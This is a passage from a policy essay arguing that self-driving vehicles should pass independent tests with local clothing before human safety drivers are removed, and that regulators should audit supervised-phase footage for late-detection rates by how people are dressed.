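The reflective-clothing results are another good argument for requiring independent tests before a vehicle is allowed in a new place. Cars already on sale failed to brake for reflective strips or workwear, and the public learned of this from motoring organisations and an insurers' institute. Any monitoring by the manufacturers had either missed the problem or not led to a fix in those cars. The comparison is imperfect because those were driver-assistance systems, which typically get less scrutiny after sale than a robotaxi fleet. But in both cases, monitoring finds people the detector noticed late more easily than those it never noticed. Pedestrians, unlike passengers, also have not agreed to take part in a trial.

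In the United States, policy has recently moved away from outside checks. NHTSA had proposed AV STEP, a voluntary programme for automated vehicles in which companies would have submitted independent assessments of their safety processes. It withdrew the proposal in 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles*.

A track test can reveal a large weakness, such as detecting 90% of people in trousers but only 60% of people in robes, in about 30 runs per outfit, as calculated earlier. A test laboratory can do that in a few nights, so it makes little sense to discover a gap of that size on public streets. Small weaknesses take thousands of encounters to detect, and no regulator could reasonably demand that a track test rule them out. An independent test with local clothing should therefore come before the operator removes the human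 driver, and monitoring should be used to find the smaller weaknesses.

The supervised phase narrows the dispute further, because developers already collect thousands of encounters then, with someone ready to brake. If they labelled clothing in that footage and gave a regulator the late-detection rate for each group, the regulator would have much of what an independent road test could provide, without a long delay. The regulator would still need to check a random sample of the raw video, because the company decides what counts as an encounter and its software may have selected the clips.

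Companies may object that these figures are commercially sensitive, or that labelling people by dress intrudes on their privacy. A regulator can keep the figures confidential. The labels could simply say "legs covered" or "head covered", without recording a person's religion or identity.
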